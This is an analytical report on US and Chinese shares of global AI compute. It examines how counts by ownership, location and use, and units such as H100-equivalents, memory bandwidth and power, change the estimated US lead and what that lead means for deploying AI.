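# The US share of global AI compute and its effect on deploying AI at scale, compared with China

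## What the claim says and the terms it uses

AI compute is the processing capacity of the specialised chips that train and run AI models. The United States has more of it than any other country. A common claim in policy writing is that the United States controls about two-thirds of the world's AI compute and can therefore put AI products into use far more widely than China. This claim contains four statements, and a reader can accept some of them and reject the rest.

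1. The United States holds about two-thirds of the world's AI compute.
2. Compute limits how much AI a country can deploy, that is, make available to users and run at the volume those users want.
3. The United States can therefore deploy more AI than China, or already does.
4. Deployment at scale is what leadership in AI consists of.

Counting chips can, at least in principle, establish a country's share of global AI compute, but not whether chips are what it runs short of first. A shortage of electricity or paying customers would also limit deployment. Having the capacity to deploy AI at scale is also different from doing so. A country with enough compute to serve a billion users may use it for research instead, or build services that few people want. Adoption, the actual use of AI by people, firms and public bodies, is distinct from both capacity and deployment. What counts as leadership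 is partly a matter of definition, which measurement cannot settle.

### Chips, models and the companies that run them

Most of the arithmetic in an AI model is multiplying large grids of numbers. An AI chip is a processor built to do many of these multiplications at once. Nvidia, the American market leader, sells chips called GPUs. Google designs its own, called TPUs, and Huawei's Ascend line is the best-known Chinese alternative.

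These chips differ greatly in speed, so analysts convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip from 2023. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes dividing a chip's peak number of operations per second at 8-bit precision by the H100's, so a chip with a third of the H100's rated speed counts as a third of an H100. The conversion leaves out memory capacity, memory bandwidth and software quality. Analysts who use the unit know that these all affect how much work a chip does in practice, but they have no better unit.

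A data centre houses thousands of chips like these, along with their power supply, cooling and networking. A cluster is a group of chips wired together to work on a single job. Some writers use "compute" to include data centres and other infrastructure, as Egan (2025) does in *Global Compute and National Security*, a report for the Center for a New American Security. H100-equivalents, however, measure only the chips.

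Hyperscalers are the largest cloud and data-centre companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle. Kyle Chan testified to a US House committee in April 2026 that Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba, one of China's biggest AI companies, planned to invest a little over $53 billion across three years. Hyperscalers use some of their chips themselves and rent out many of the rest. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry's hardware, OpenAI gets its compute mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. A chip's owner and its user are therefore often different companies, and may be in different countries.

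Those chips do two broad kinds of work, training and inference. Training is the computation that produces a model, in which the developer feeds it data and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters or "weights", until its output is good. Inference is the computation that runs the finished model to answer a request or carry out a task. A developer trains each version of a model once, but every request requires inference.

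Models read and write in tokens, units of text that average about three-quarters of an English word, so a 300-word answer is about 400 tokens. If a million people each ask for ten such answers a day, the company behind the product has to generate four billion tokens daily. Each token takes chip time, which is the basis for the idea that compute limits deployment. Every answer therefore adds to the company's costs, whereas an extra user of a word processor costs its maker almost nothing.

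Who does that computing depends on how the developer releases the model. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* defines a model's weights as the final mathematical parameters that encode what the system has learned. Many American companies keep their best models' weights private and sell access. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone may download the model and run it on their own or rented chips. An open-weight model from Hangzhou can therefore answer questions on a server in Virginia without using any of its Chinese developer's chips.

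### Where the two-thirds figure comes from

In December 2025, the blogger Stephen Van Tran published a survey of the rivalry between the United States and China. He wrote that the United States "controls roughly two-thirds of global AI compute" and that its chip manufacturing is 5 to 15 years ahead of China's. He credits both figures to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank.

The most likely source is the Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership*, a commentary from the week in December 2025 when President Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. It gives the same range of five to fifteen years, but not the two-thirds figure. It puts the US share of global AI computing power at 74 percent and China's at 14 percent as of mid-2025, and describes no method for either figure. Another Atlantic Council text could be the source of "two-thirds",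 but Van Tran does not identify one. The 74 percent probably became "roughly two-thirds" in the retelling, in which case the popular version understates the original figure.

The 74 and 14 percent probably come from a count of clusters. Epoch AI found that in May 2025 the United States contained about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance, and China 15 percent. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study from the month before, found that the United States hosted 75 percent. Both figures describe location, as does *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper that puts almost three-quarters on American soil. "Controls" means something different, because a count by location leaves out a data centre that Microsoft owns in Europe and includes any chips in Texas that a foreign company rents.

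Epoch AI has published a measured figure close to two-thirds, but it covers only five American companies. Using records of chip purchases, Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Its newsletter rounded this to "about two-thirds of the world's compute". The estimate came out in April 2026, too late to be Van Tran's source, though some people who repeat the number now may well have it in mind. It would be too low as a figure for the whole country because it omits all other American owners.

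Other versions of the claim differ in what they count and how clearly they define it. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* puts the US share of advanced chips suitable for AI development at about 75 percent as of 2024, China's at 15 percent and everyone else's at 10 percent. The Indian broadcaster NDTV reports a US share of 75 percent of capacity in one paragraph and "about 60-75 per cent" later in the same article, a range whose midpoint is close to two-thirds.

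Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the official American version of the claim in Dallas in September 2026. He said the US had 50 percent of global computing power in 2025 and would have 80 percent by 2028, with China at 15 percent, according to IANS's *US to have 80 per cent of global computing power by 2028* (2026). His 2025 figure is about 25 percentage points below the US share in cluster counts for that year. He may have meant all computing, not only AI. IANS describes "computing power" as including chips, data centres and energy infrastructure, which seem hard to combine into one percentage.

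The comparison with China depends more on China's share than on the American one. If the United States has two-thirds of global AI compute, China could have up to a third, which would make the American lead only two to one. With the Atlantic Council's figure of 14 percent for China, the lead is nearly five to one. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, excluding what they rent abroad, and with that figure the lead is about thirteen to one. Raising the American share from 67 to 77 percent changes these ratios by about 15 percent.

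Van Tran does not draw the usual conclusion from the figure. The same post lists "the sheer scale of industrial AI deployment" among the areas where China leads.

### Export controls and Heim's argument

China's smaller share is partly the result of American policy. Export controls are US and allied rules that restrict the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Egan dates the equipment controls to 2019 and the chip controls to 2022, with further tightening in 2023, 2024 and 2025. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the controls were meant to cut Chinese firms off from the most advanced AI hardware and to keep China's own chip industry from replacing it. In January 2026 the Commerce Department loosened the rules by allowing case-by-case licences for chips up to the H200, as IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer for the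 United States?* (2026) explains. In November it tightened them with a rule on remote access, the renting of chips in other countries through a cloud service. ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) describes that rule as an attempt to close a gap in the controls.

By early 2025 DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, had released a model about as good as one OpenAI had released some four months earlier. US export controls restricted China's access to chips, so the release raised doubts about how much the controls and the American lead in compute mattered.

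The strongest answer came from Lennart Heim, who then led compute research at a policy centre within RAND, an American research institute. The newsletter ChinaTalk published it on 29 April 2025 as *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, and RAND republished it on 2 May as *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap*. Heim conceded that Chinese models would probably match American ones within the year, which most defenders of the controls then disputed. But he argued that the United States had an advantage in the total amount of compute.

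Heim compares compute to factory equipment. A manufacturer with few production lines can still make one flagship product, but it cannot make that product cheaply or in great volume, or try out many new ones alongside it. A rival with ten factories spreads its fixed costs over far more units and has lines to spare for experiments. By the same reasoning, chip controls do little to stop any single training run, since a country can always give its best project priority. They mainly affect how many companies can work at the frontier, how many models they can train at the same time, and how many users those models can serve. Heim points out that even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models.

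The essay illustrates this with a chart of two stacked bars, one for the American share of total compute (77 percent) and one for the Chinese share (12 percent). Each bar is divided into research and development, training, deployment and other uses. The figures are Heim's, as of April 2025.

A hypothetical example shows why having a smaller share of compute matters more for deployment than for training. Suppose one frontier training run uses 1 percent of the world's compute. Both countries can easily spare that, and each gets a competitive model. Now suppose five companies in each country each do such a run. The United States has 72 percent of the world's compute left for everything else, and China has 7 percent. The US lead grows from about six to one in total compute to about ten to one in what remains for serving users, because the same 5 percent is a much larger part of China's total.

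Heim also describes AI systems as "virtual employees" that do the work of remote colleagues. Each needs compute to run, so the number an economy can employ depends directly on how much compute it has. Heim argues that the United States, with roughly ten times China's compute, can employ proportionally more of them in drug discovery, logistics, robotics and AI research itself. Their output makes the economy more productive, which strengthens national power, and the advantage compounds. Compute also matters for foreign policy, because a country short of it has little left over for selling AI services abroad and few advanced chips to export.

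Heim's figure of ten times as many AI workers does not match the chart in the same essay, where the ratio is 77 to 12, or about 6.4. The text of the essay does not explain the difference.

Heim also expected the controls to hurt Chinese training more over time, because developers were training on ever more chips. They used two in 2012 and clusters of hundreds of thousands in 2025. To match a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200s, a Chinese company might need 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C, which would use more energy and make the work harder to split among the chips. Heim did not claim that the controls had worked well, and much of the essay lists their failures. The largest was a breach that let Huawei obtain enough chip dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to equal about a million H100s.

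Egan, who reaches much the same conclusion as Heim, argues that even as algorithms improve, the amount of compute available still determines how sophisticated a country's deployed systems are and how many it can run. Egan accepts that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability halves about every eight months. Efficiency gains let a country do more with a large stock of chips as well as a small one.

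People who repeat the argument in Heim's essay often omit two qualifications. Heim writes that the compute advantage will matter greatly "if leveraged strategically", and that the true metric of AI leadership "might lie" in deployment.

### What the argument has to assume

The argument from a share of the world's chips to leadership in AI depends on several other premises. Heim states some of them and leaves others implicit.

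1. **The count covers the right compute.** What matters for deployment is the compute that a country's companies can put to work, including whatever they rent abroad. That may differ from what they own and from what stands on the country's territory.

2. **A unit of compute yields about as much service in either country.** "Proportionally more" workers follows only if both countries run models of similar efficiency, and keep their chips similarly busy.

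3. **Both countries divide their compute in a similar way.** Heim says they do. If one of them put far more of its stock into research, total capacity would be a poor guide to how much it had left for users.

4. **Chips are the scarce input.** Electricity, money, skilled staff and willing customers must all be less of a constraint than compute, in China at least.

5. **A country's compute serves that country's economy.** Hyperscalers sell to customers all over the world, so part of the American total does work for people elsewhere. Some of it runs Chinese open-weight models.

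6. **Additional AI work keeps its value.** Ten times as many virtual employees amount to a large economic advantage only if the last ones hired still find something useful to do.

7. **The gap lasts.** An advantage that compounds needs years in which to do so.

8. **Deployment is the right measure of who leads.** Heim has since acknowledged that people disagree about this. In TIME (2026), Heim notes that there are many interpretations of what companies and governments are racing towards, with deployment in the economy as one and building robots as another. Chan makes the American advantage conditional in a similar way: it would be decisive if everything came down to compute and the race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can.

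## How to count each country's share of AI compute

Published estimates of the American lead over China in AI compute range from about three to one to thirteen to one. Much of that spread comes from differences in method. Analysts have to decide which country to credit with each chip, what unit to measure compute in, and where to get the data. Any of these decisions can change China's share by a factor of two or more, and each of the common choices is reasonable for some questions.

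### Whom to credit with a chip

The American company Oracle supplies ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, with a cluster of AI chips in Johor, Malaysia. Those chips count toward the US share if analysts count by ownership, Malaysia's if they count by location, and China's if they count by use.

Counting compute by location is right for questions about electricity, land and local law. Counting by owner shows which companies earn money from the chips and decide who may rent them. Counting by user is most relevant to the argument about deployment but is the hardest to do, because cloud companies rarely disclose how much each customer rents.

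"User" here usually means the company that runs the model. When a Brazilian bank asks ChatGPT a question, the user of the chips is OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* introduces a dataset that counts this way, by AI developer. In Epoch AI's better-known dataset of chip owners, rented chips count toward the cloud company's total, so OpenAI and Anthropic hardly appear. The choice of method doesn't change the US total, because the cloud companies and the developers renting from them are both American. It matters a good deal for China, because Chinese companies rent chips from foreign ones.

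ChinaTalk's April 2026 estimate adds up the compute that Chinese companies can obtain by every route. The shares below use its world total of 20 million H100-equivalents.

| How Chinese companies get the compute | H100-equivalents | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips, bought legally | 463,000 | 2.3% |
| Huawei chips | 701,000 | 3.5% |
| Chips from other Chinese designers | 204,000 | 1.0% |
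| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 2.3% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 5.1% |
| Total | 2,846,000 | 14.2% |

Together, the legal purchases and the Huawei chips come to 5.8 percent. As expected, this is close to Epoch AI's ownership figure of just over 5 percent, since ChinaTalk took most of those numbers from Epoch AI. The ownership figure leaves out the rest of the compute in the table, so counting by use more than doubles China's share.

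The additions are also the least certain part of the total. ChinaTalk gives a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million H100-equivalents for the total, or 9 to 24 percent of the world's compute. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) has a higher median for smuggled chips, 660,000, which would raise China's share to about 15 percent. ChinaTalk puts that share at about an eighth, though 2.8 million out of 20 million is closer to a seventh.

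A second estimate gives a reason to trust the total more than its range suggests. Nick Corvino, also writing for ChinaTalk, estimated how much compute China would need to train and serve the models it has, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two writers compared results only after finishing. With uncertainties this large, the agreement may be partly luck, and ChinaTalk claims confidence only to within an order of magnitude.

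Counting by use changes the American share much less. Even if American companies owned all of the million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies rent, counting those chips as Chinese would lower the American share by only five percentage points. A count by use can also count the same capacity twice, because American customers could rent many of the same chips.

### What unit to count in

The simplest unit is the chip. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* used data from the research firm SemiAnalysis to project that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million, or 3.1 to 1. The American figure consists of 13.26 million chips at AI developers and hyperscalers and 1.05 million at smaller cloud companies and commercial data centres. The Chinese figure consists of 2.69 million Nvidia chips in versions made for the Chinese market and 1.9 million from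 Huawei. It leaves out smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. (A heading in the same paper gives China 4.8 million, but the items under it add up to 4.6 million.)

This is the smallest published estimate of the US lead in AI chips, mainly because it counts slow and fast chips equally. CSIS acknowledges that the gap in computing power is larger. ChinaTalk's data allow a rough conversion. Nvidia's H20, which was designed to comply with the export rules, counts as 0.15 of an H100, the average Huawei chip as about 0.56, and the older A800s and H800s as about 0.65 on average. At those rates, China's 4.6 million chips equal 1.9 million H100s. If the American chips average one H100-equivalent each, which roughly fits Epoch AI's total for the hyperscalers, the US lead is nearly 8 to 1 in computing power, compared with 3.1 to 1 in number of chips.

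The projection also looks too high for China even as a count of chips. CSIS expected 1.9 million H20s and similar chips, but ChinaTalk finds that Chinese customers had bought about 1.5 million by the time sales stopped in April 2025. CSIS puts the number of A800s and H800s at 790,000, compared with ChinaTalk's figure of fewer than 240,000. It puts the number of Huawei chips at 1.9 million, compared with the 1.25 million ChinaTalk gets from Epoch AI's data.

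Counting chips also distorts measures of growth. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page gives an example from Google's supplier Broadcom. Broadcom shipped about 65 percent more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but their combined processing speed doubled because the newer chips were faster.

The H100-equivalent is based on a chip's **rated processing speed**, but a chip has several rated speeds. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Nvidia also advertises a "sparse" rating, which is twice as high again and applies when the chip can skip zeros in a calculation. Epoch AI's *FAQ* specifies the non-sparse 8-bit rating, about 2 petaflops (two thousand trillion operations per second). CSIS counts each H100 as 4 petaflops, which matches the sparse 8-bit rating.

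A government's figure for national AI compute can't be compared with other estimates unless we know which chip rating it uses. For example, a reader of ChinaTalk's estimate pointed to a speech in which a Chinese official put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. That equals about 400,000 H100s if the official meant the sparse 8-bit rating, 800,000 at the ordinary 8-bit rating and 1.6 million at the 16-bit rating.

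**Memory bandwidth** is the rate at which a chip can read data from its memory. To generate a token, the chip has to read the model's parameters, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. Bandwidth can therefore matter more than processing speed for inference. The H20 is the important case because Nvidia cut its processing speed to satisfy the export rules but gave it a great deal of bandwidth. ChinaTalk calls it arguably better than an H100 at serving users, yet 1.5 million H20s count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. Counting each as a full H100 would raise the Chinese holdings in Epoch AI's ledger from about 1.2 million to 2.4 million H100-equivalents.

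In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and the connections between chips. The world's capacity for agentic work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year by this measure. The same stock of chips grew 2.6-fold when measured by 8-bit processing speed. A country's share could also differ between the two measures if its chips are unusually strong or weak in memory.

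China's share of AI compute by ownership is largest when chips are measured by **electric power**. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, uses Epoch AI's data to measure each region's chips in gigawatts. China's share is then about 11 percent instead of 5.

Both numbers are for the same chips. Suppose the world's AI chips have 100 units of processing speed and draw 100 units of power. Chips owned by Chinese companies provide 5 units of the speed and, using Europe 2031's more exact figure, draw 11.5 units of the power, or 2.3 units of power per unit of speed. The rest of the world's chips draw 88.5 units of power for 95 units of speed, or 0.93 per unit. Chinese-owned chips therefore draw about two and a half times as much electricity for the same rated speed. Part of the reason is that Huawei's chips are less efficient. The H20 also contributes, because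 it has about a seventh of the H100's rated speed but needs far more than a seventh of its power.

Europe 2031 acknowledges that gigawatts overstate China's share of compute. It uses them because its readers have to plan electricity grids, and because Europe and the United States run the same hardware, so the unit does not distort its main comparison. For China, 5 percent is the better measure of its share of processing power, and 11 percent is the better measure of how much electricity it has committed to AI. The 5 percent figure is probably too low for inference because the H20 has high memory bandwidth.

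Power figures can also mislead in two ways. First, Epoch AI adds up the rated power of the chips alone, while a whole data centre draws roughly twice as much, so comparing chip gigawatts with building gigawatts introduces an error of about a factor of two. Second, figures for data centres in general include buildings that run websites, company databases and everything else in the cloud. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, put total data-centre capacity at the end of 2026 at 56 gigawatts in the United States, over 24 in China and about 31 in the other regions they track. On these figures, the United States leads China by only 2.3 to 1 and has about half of the total, close to the 50 percent that Bessent gave for 2025. China's total is also hard to establish, since published estimates differ by a factor of fifteen, according to the same paper.

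### Where the data come from

Most of the 75 percent figures come from Epoch AI's cluster dataset, for which researchers list every large cluster they can find and add them up. According to Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation*, the researchers searched Google for terms such as "GPU cluster" and used the language model GPT-4o to pick out the clusters in the resulting articles. They added systems from public rankings and GPU rental marketplaces, then looked up each cluster's chips, owner and location by hand. The list grew to over 500 clusters.

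The clusters in Epoch AI's sample held only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing capacity as of March 2025. Epoch AI believes the sample is broadly representative, and if the missing clusters resemble the known ones, each country's estimated share will be about right. However, coverage varies by chip, and the sample includes 20 to 37 percent of all H100s but only 12 percent of the older A100s.

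If the researchers were half as likely to find a Chinese cluster as any other, China's 15 parts in 100 should be 30, which makes the total 115. The American share then falls from 75 to 65 percent, and China's rises to 26 percent. Such an undercount is plausible, since CSIS expects China to hide large clusters, for example inside aluminium smelters, where their electricity use would not stand out. But sales data give China much less than 15 percent, which suggests that the census missed more American compute than Chinese, perhaps because hyperscalers spread a lot of it across sites that never make the news.

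Epoch AI has since replaced the dataset with one that tracks individual sites, partly with satellite images. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that by July 2026 the new dataset covered more than 60 large sites, running or under construction, with the equivalent of about 12 million H100s. That is about 27 percent of the AI compute then deployed. China had three of the 60 largest sites. This count cannot be converted into a national share of compute because the sites differ greatly in size. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

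Compute can also be estimated from chip sales rather than by looking for clusters. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses each vendor's revenue and average prices to estimate how many chips it has sold, then divides those chips among the buyers. Nvidia does not name its customers, but it discloses that a handful of hyperscalers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Financial analysts attributed 19 percent of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft through 2024. Data centres brought in about 88 percent of Nvidia's total revenue, so Microsoft accounted for about 21 percent of data-centre revenue.

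The researchers then check such figures against the investment that buyers report. Microsoft's figure was consistent with its reported investment, but Meta's looked too low. If Meta had kept its earlier 11 percent share of Nvidia's data-centre sales, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of its investment in 2025, which is unlikely during an AI boom. The researchers therefore raised Meta's share to about 13 percent. Chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves are easier to assign, because each company gets all of its own. All of Huawei's chips go to China.

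This method covers most of the market, which makes it much stronger than a census of a sixth of it. One striking result is that Google alone owns about 25 percent of the world's AI compute, nearly five times as much as all Chinese companies together. But the ledger has gaps of its own:

- It covers five chip designers: Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei. China's smaller designers, such as Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head, would add about one percentage point to China's share.
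- It records chips when the vendor delivers them, sometimes to a server assembler, and weeks or months can pass before they run. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, relays a Reuters report that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for shipment to the mainland. An H200 has the same rated speed as an H100, so that stockpile equals about half of everything in Epoch AI's Chinese column at the end of 2025.
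- It does not give a total for the United States. The five hyperscalers own 71 percent and Chinese companies just over 5, which leaves about 24 percent with other owners. Some of these are American, including CoreWeave and xAI. Others are not: projects backed by governments outside the United States made up about 15 percent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025. All the ledger can establish is that American companies own more than 71 percent and less than 95.

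Errors in the ledger can also be large compared with China's share. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in April 2026 the researchers found they had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, once under Oracle and once under other owners. The error added about a million H100-equivalents to the world total, nearly as much as the ledger lists for all of China.

A third method uses customs records. From trade data and domestic production, Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that 72 percent of the AI compute delivered since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including what China makes for itself. Unlike the census, this method does not depend on companies announcing their data centres, and unlike the ledger, it shows where chips went. However, it depends on shipments being declared honestly. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*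 reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

Every estimate of a country's share needs a date, because the world total is growing quickly. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that the world's stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a country whose stock stayed the same would lose half its share in seven months. Liang's figures imply a world total of about 44 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026, more than double the 20 million half a year earlier. Many writers still quote the 75 percent figure from early 2025, before most of the chips now running were made.

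### The Pilz and Khan estimates

The most recent comparison comes from a December 2026 report by Pilz and Khan for the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. Pilz was also the lead author of *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the 2025 paper on the cluster census. The IFP report gives several ratios side by side, so readers can see how each choice of method affects the ratio.

The United States has 11 times as much AI compute as China when compute is counted by location, and 8.1 times as much when it is counted by user. The lead should shrink by roughly this much if Chinese companies rent a substantial amount of compute abroad. Measured by memory bandwidth, the lead is 6.2 to 1. This fits ChinaTalk's point about the H20, that Chinese companies have chips that are better at moving data than their rated speed suggests.

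Pilz and Khan also compare the top five AI developers in each country, which gives a ratio of 10 to 1, and project how much compute ByteDance and DeepSeek will have access to. Their 80 percent interval for the top-five ratio is 6 to 18, and all of their other ratios fall within it. The 8.1 figure is therefore not precise to the decimal, and it is compatible with the estimates of 9 to 1 in Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) and roughly 7 to 1 in Dan Wang's essay *America and China* (Freedom Frequency, November 2026).

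IFP, the publisher, has taken a side in the debate over export controls, arguing that while chips are scarce, each H200 exported to China reduces American computing power by more than it increases China's. This could bias its numbers, but the direction is hard to guess, because a supporter of the controls can cite a large American lead as proof that they work or a small one as proof that they need tightening.

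The ratio by location is harder to reconcile with other work. Epoch AI's customs data on where chips have ended up give a US-to-China ratio of 72 to 10, or about 7 to 1. Timing could explain part of the difference, since the customs figure covers everything since 2022 and China's share of the ledger has been falling. The ratio by user is similarly hard to reconcile with ChinaTalk's figures. If China could use 14 percent of the world's compute at the end of 2025 and the United States about 70 percent, the US lead was 5 to 1. American purchases during 2026 may have widened the lead since then, or ChinaTalk's estimate of rented chips may be too high.

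| Source | Date | What it counts | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, clusters | May 2025 | Location of known clusters, by processing speed | 75% | 15% | 5 to 1 |
| CSIS | End of 2025, projected | Number of chips, without smuggled or rented ones | 14.3 million | 4.6 million | 3.1 to 1 |
| Epoch AI, owners | End of 2025 | Ownership, by processing speed | 71% (five companies) | just over 5% | about 13 to 1 |
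| Europe 2031 | 2026 | Ownership, by electric power | – | about 11% | – |
| ChinaTalk | April 2026 | Use, with smuggled and rented chips | – | 14% | – |
| Epoch AI, imports | 2022 to 2026 | Where chips ended up, from customs records | 72% | about 10% | about 7 to 1 |
| Pilz and Khan | December 2026 | Location | – | – | 11 to 1 |
| Pilz and Khan | December 2026 | Use | – | – | 8.1 to 1 |
| Pilz and Khan | December 2026 | Memory bandwidth | – | – | 6.2 to 1 |
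| Pilz and Khan | December 2026 | Top five developers | – | – | 10 to 1 |

The ratio based on who uses the chips is the most relevant to deployment, and memory bandwidth is probably a better unit than processing speed for serving users. A reasonable working figure is between six and eight to one. The thirteen-to-one ratio based on ownership is accurate for what it measures, but it leaves out the smuggled and rented chips that Chinese companies use.

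### Why a share and a ratio are different claims

A ratio compares two countries. A share also depends on how much everyone else has. Suppose the American lead by use is 8.1 to 1. Of every 9.1 units of compute that the two countries have between them, the United States has 8.1, or 89 percent. If all other countries together hold 25 percent of the world's compute, the two rivals divide the remaining 75, and the American share is 89 percent of 75, or about 67 percent. If the others hold only 15 percent, the American share is about 76 percent. In general:

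US share = (1 − share of other countries) × ratio ÷ (ratio + 1)

Two writers can agree on the US lead over China even if one reports that the United States has two-thirds of the world's AI compute and the other reports three-quarters. China's share barely changes, from about 8 percent with the first figure to about 9 percent with the second.

It is more common to make the reverse mistake and read a fall in the American share as a sign that China is catching up. A new data centre in the United Arab Emirates for local customers lowers the American share but leaves the ratio of American to Chinese compute unchanged.

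The share held by countries other than the United States and China is uncertain: it is 10 percent in the cluster census and about 18 percent in the customs data. If it is 18 percent and the United States leads China by 8.1 to 1, the American share would be about 73 percent. This estimate is rough because it combines a share based on location with a ratio based on use, but it suggests that "two-thirds" is a little low.

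Mixing sources without noticing causes larger errors. A writer might take the hyperscalers' 71 percent from the ownership data and China's 15 percent from the cluster data, and conclude that the US lead is less than five to one. That ratio compares what five companies owned at the end of 2025 with where a sample of clusters was located in the spring, so it doesn't measure the US lead over China.

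### What "control" can mean

None of these counts measures control, the word used in the popular claim. Private companies own most of the compute and rent it to customers in many countries. In Johor, Oracle can set the terms on which ByteDance uses Oracle's chips, Malaysia's government has authority over the land and electricity supply, and ByteDance chooses which models to run. The US government can forbid American companies to sell certain things to certain customers, but that power does not let it decide what the chips are used for instead.

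In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) find the same split between ownership and location throughout the AI supply chain. They divide the chain into 137 elements and record which countries have a position in each. Companies headquartered in Switzerland account for nine positions, but activity on Swiss territory accounts for only one. Vietnam has one position through its companies and four through activity on its territory. What a government can do depends partly on whether its connection is through ownership or location, but Liu and Turobov conclude that neither establishes government control by itself.

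Even shares based on ownership are less precise than they look, because Epoch AI attributes chips to owners informally, without legal criteria. Outside investors or data-centre developers own part of some xAI sites, for instance, and lenders may have a claim on others. Epoch AI's "China" category covers companies based in China and does not imply any role for the Chinese state.

Europe 2031 describes a different kind of control, closer to leverage. It argues that if a continent owns a meaningful share of the world's compute, foreign companies and governments will hesitate to cut it off from their AI models. That may be true, but the threat works only if a government can get private owners to withhold their compute, and a count of chips doesn't show whether it can.

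Sales to foreign customers further weaken the claim of control. Data centres full of American chips also serve Chinese models (Bresnick, 2026). ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers what percentage of their compute serves companies headquartered in China, and none would give a figure. ChinaTalk argues that the US government cannot know either unless it requires cloud companies to identify their customers.

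## How to convert computing capacity into users and agents served

The number of people either country can serve depends on more than the lead of six or eight to one in chips. It also depends on how many tokens a chip handles per second, how much of the day it is busy, how many tokens each user needs, and how many chips research and training leave free. Companies publish very little of this information. The best public record is DeepSeek's figures for a single day, released in early 2025, and independent benchmarks show some of what has changed since.

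### The arithmetic behind a token

To produce a token, a model multiplies the numbers that represent the text by its parameters and adds up the results. Each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, so the usual rule is two operations per parameter per token.

The rule counts only active parameters. Many large models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which each layer contains many separate blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. DeepSeek's V3 model has 671 billion parameters but activates only 37 billion per token, according to Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025). A token therefore takes about 74 billion operations, and would take about 18 times as many if every parameter were active.

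DeepSeek served its models on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with a rated speed of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Dividing that by 74 billion operations per token gives a ceiling of about 26,700 tokens per second for each chip. The chips averaged 1,850 tokens per second when generating answers, or 7 percent of the ceiling. Most of the difference has to do with memory.

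### Why writing is slower than reading

A model first processes the whole prompt, a phase called prefill, and then generates the answer one token at a time, a phase called decode.

All the tokens of a prompt are available from the start, so the chip can read a block of parameters from memory once and apply it to thousands of tokens together. Calculation takes most of the time, so the chip's processing speed limits how fast it can process the prompt. When the model generates an answer, each token depends on the one before it. The chip has to read the active parameters from memory again for every token, which takes most of the time, so memory bandwidth limits how fast it can produce the answer.

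The H800 shows how far apart these two limits are. At one byte per parameter, 37 billion parameters take up 37 gigabytes. DeepSeek reports that its software can read about 3,000 gigabytes per second from an H800's memory, enough to fetch those parameters 81 times. A chip writing for one user could therefore produce at most 81 tokens per second, though it could do the arithmetic for 26,700. (This ignores the fact that the full model is far too big for one chip.)

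The remedy is batching, in which the chip generates text for many users at once, so that each fetch from memory yields one token for every user in the batch. For an ordinary model with 37 billion parameters, the memory and compute limits would be equal at a batch size of about 330.

A mixture of experts needs much larger batches, because different users' tokens activate different experts. Aleph Alpha notes that a large batch may force the system to load nearly all 671 billion parameters, not just 37 billion. By the same arithmetic, the batch would then have to be about 6,000. DeepSeek spread the experts over 144 chips, so that each chip holds only a few and receives tokens for them from a very large pool of users. This works only for a company with a lot of traffic, so a hospital running the same model on its own servers will get far fewer tokens out of each chip than DeepSeek does.

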